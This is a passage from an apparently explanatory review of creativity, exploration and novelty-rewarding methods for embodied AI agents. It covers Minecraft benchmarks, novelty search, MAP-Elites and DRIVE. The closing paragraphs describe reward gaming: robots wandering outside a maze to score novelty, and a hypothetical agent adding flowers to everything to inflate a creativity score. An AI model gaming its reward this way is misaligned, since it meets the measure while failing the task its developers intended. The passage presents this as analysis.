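The two robot studies cover variety, such as different paths to the same bowl, rather than inventive solutions. For Minecraft, the only clue is that reward training made little difference to VPT's score for creative attempts, but that score was already too low to fall much.

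### Missing skill and missing knowledge

An agent also needs enough skill to build an inventive design. If the design needs 20 blocks and the agent places each one correctly 90% of the time, it will finish without a mistake in only 12% of attempts. MCU's score should count failed attempts, but a judge can't tell from three scattered blocks that the agent was trying to build a tower. This may be why STEVE-1 scored lower for creativity on open-ended tasks.

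Poor motor control can't be the only problem, at least for language models, because the dull buildings in MineAnyBuild came from models that didn't have to place the blocks themselves.

To improvise, an agent also needs to know what objects can do. CreativityBench found that models often name a suitable object but choose the wrong part of it. In a preliminary experiment, Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 problems from MacGyver, an older benchmark of household improvisation. One prompt asked only for a solution, while the other made the model list the tools, divide them into parts, work out each part's properties and uses, and check the constraints. The longer prompt raised the average feasibility rating only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5, and its answers did worse on creativity.

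Qian and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of objects that they can flexibly recombine. That is plausible, but the checklist may also have steered the model towards safe answers. A lack of physical knowledge also wouldn't explain why an agent doesn't add flowers to a house, since adding them takes no insight into how flowers work.

### Giving up the search

An agent may also miss an unusual solution because it doesn't look around enough. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested exploration by vision-language models, using tasks built from MCU's list. They removed tasks that depend on Minecraft's peculiar rules and combined the rest into 813 tasks with up to four linked parts, or hops. The instruction leaves out the earlier parts, so it may ask for a block without mentioning that the agent first has to get a tool. Each agent had three minutes of game time.

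| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% |

Longer tasks offer more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the drop. If Claude Opus 4.6 had completed each part as reliably as it completed one-hop tasks (77.7%), it would have finished 60% of the two-hop tasks and 36% of the four-hop tasks. But the share of parts it completed fell to 57% with two hops and then hardly changed (55% with three and 53% with four). The difficulty seems to start as soon as a task has a hidden requirement.

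Tasks that a model didn't solve early usually stayed unsolved until time ran out. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it needed an average of 73 of the 1,800 available steps, or about seven seconds of play. Ju and colleagues had people sort Claude's failures on individual parts, and the most common cause was navigation. Memory also affected Claude's overall success rate, which was 23.0% with one past image, 41.1% with 20 and 37.6% with 50.

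*MineExplorer* scores task completion, so these figures don't measure inventiveness. But a model that can't find a tool it needs is unlikely to find a surprising one. Newer models may explore better. MCU's game policies, which have no language model to plan for them, may fail for other reasons.

Training can encourage exploration directly. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for reaching parts of a computer program they had not yet used, while also training their memory to recognize which parts were new. These agents explored better than the open models they were compared with. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) takes a different approach with language models that propose research ideas. Early in training, software sometimes replaces the model's chosen action with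 another, so that the model can experience useful alternatives it would otherwise have no reason to choose.

### Rewarding difference itself

Novelty search goes further and removes the goal from the reward. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe each attempt by a few numbers, called its behaviour, and score it by its average distance from the $k$ most similar earlier behaviours:

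$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest earlier behaviour to $x$.

Suppose a robot's behaviour is recorded as the point where it ends up in a maze, and earlier robots ended at (8, 3), (4, 6), (4, 3) and (0, 0). A new robot ends at (8, 6), which is 3, 4, 5 and 10 units from those points. With $k = 3$, its novelty is $(3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4$. A robot that ends at (4, 4), near two of the earlier endpoints, scores 2.4. The score does not depend on how close either robot came to the exit.

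Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer simulated robots, letting the highest-scoring networks produce the next generation. In a maze with dead ends close to the exit, novelty search, which rewards robots for ending in places other robots haven't, found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding robots for ending near the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, because it drew them into the dead ends.

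But when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now earn a high score by wandering off in a new direction outside the maze, which taught it nothing about getting through. (Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, with 2 of 100.)

Quality-diversity methods deal with this by rewarding both difference and performance. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution in each. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used it to find about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how long each leg touched the ground. When they damaged the physical robot, it tried promising gaits from the collection and updated its predictions after each trial. It typically found a working gait after about eight trials, in roughly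 a minute, and walked three to seven times as fast as with the standard gait. The store of varied gaits partly made up for weak error recognition, because the robot never had to diagnose the damage.

Somebody still has to decide which differences count. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, had GPT-4o write several measures of difference for a simulated arm. The method found an average of 376 distinct ways to grasp a mug, compared with 141 when GPT-4o wrote a single measure. An ordinary evolutionary search that rewarded only performance found none. More successes didn't always mean more variety, though. For pushing the mug, the method found over 85,000 successful motions, but they covered only about 141 distinct outcomes.

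Variety can also help an agent that is stuck. In *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of planning styles for an agent that carries objects around a simulated house. If the agent makes no progress for ten steps, the system returns to the last checkpoint and switches to the most different style it hasn't tried. With GPT-4, this scored 0.47 on the benchmark's success measure, compared with 0.31 without switching and 0.39 for CoELA, an earlier agent. Some of the gain may come from returning to the checkpoint, which appears to restore the simulated house too. A real robot couldn't do this. In a navigation test, success rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%.

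Li and colleagues built the incentive into a robot model's training. Their method, DRIVE, compares attempts from the same starting situation and gives a bonus for being different, but only to attempts that succeed. If success is worth 1, an attempt's reward is roughly

$$R = y\,(1 + \alpha d),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d$ is how different the attempt was, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an unusual method ($d = 1$) that works 92% of the time earns an average of 1.01, slightly more than a common method ($d = 0$) that always works. Li and colleagues argue that the bonus doesn't change which policies are best, but that would require it to cancel out by the end of an attempt, and a successful attempt keeps it.

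DRIVE raised π0's average success rate under unfamiliar conditions from 48.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 53.4%, and π0.5's from 71.1% to 73.1%. On a physical two-armed robot, the success rate under such conditions rose from 64% to 75%. Rewarding variety can therefore make a robot more adaptable, even if people wouldn't consider any of its methods inventive.

Greater novelty doesn't guarantee better results. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares AI agents with people who won medals in machine learning competitions. Agents using GPT-5 explored more novel solutions than the medal winners, but their work had no more impact. Among the medal winners, though, novelty increased from bronze to silver to gold.

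The same problem would arise if CraftJarvis trained an agent on MCU's creativity score. The agent could learn to put flowers next to everything it builds, much as Lehman and Stanley's robots wandered outside the maze. A bonus like DRIVE's would at least require the agent to finish the task, but the bonus could still reward adding flowers unless the measure of difference ignored decoration.
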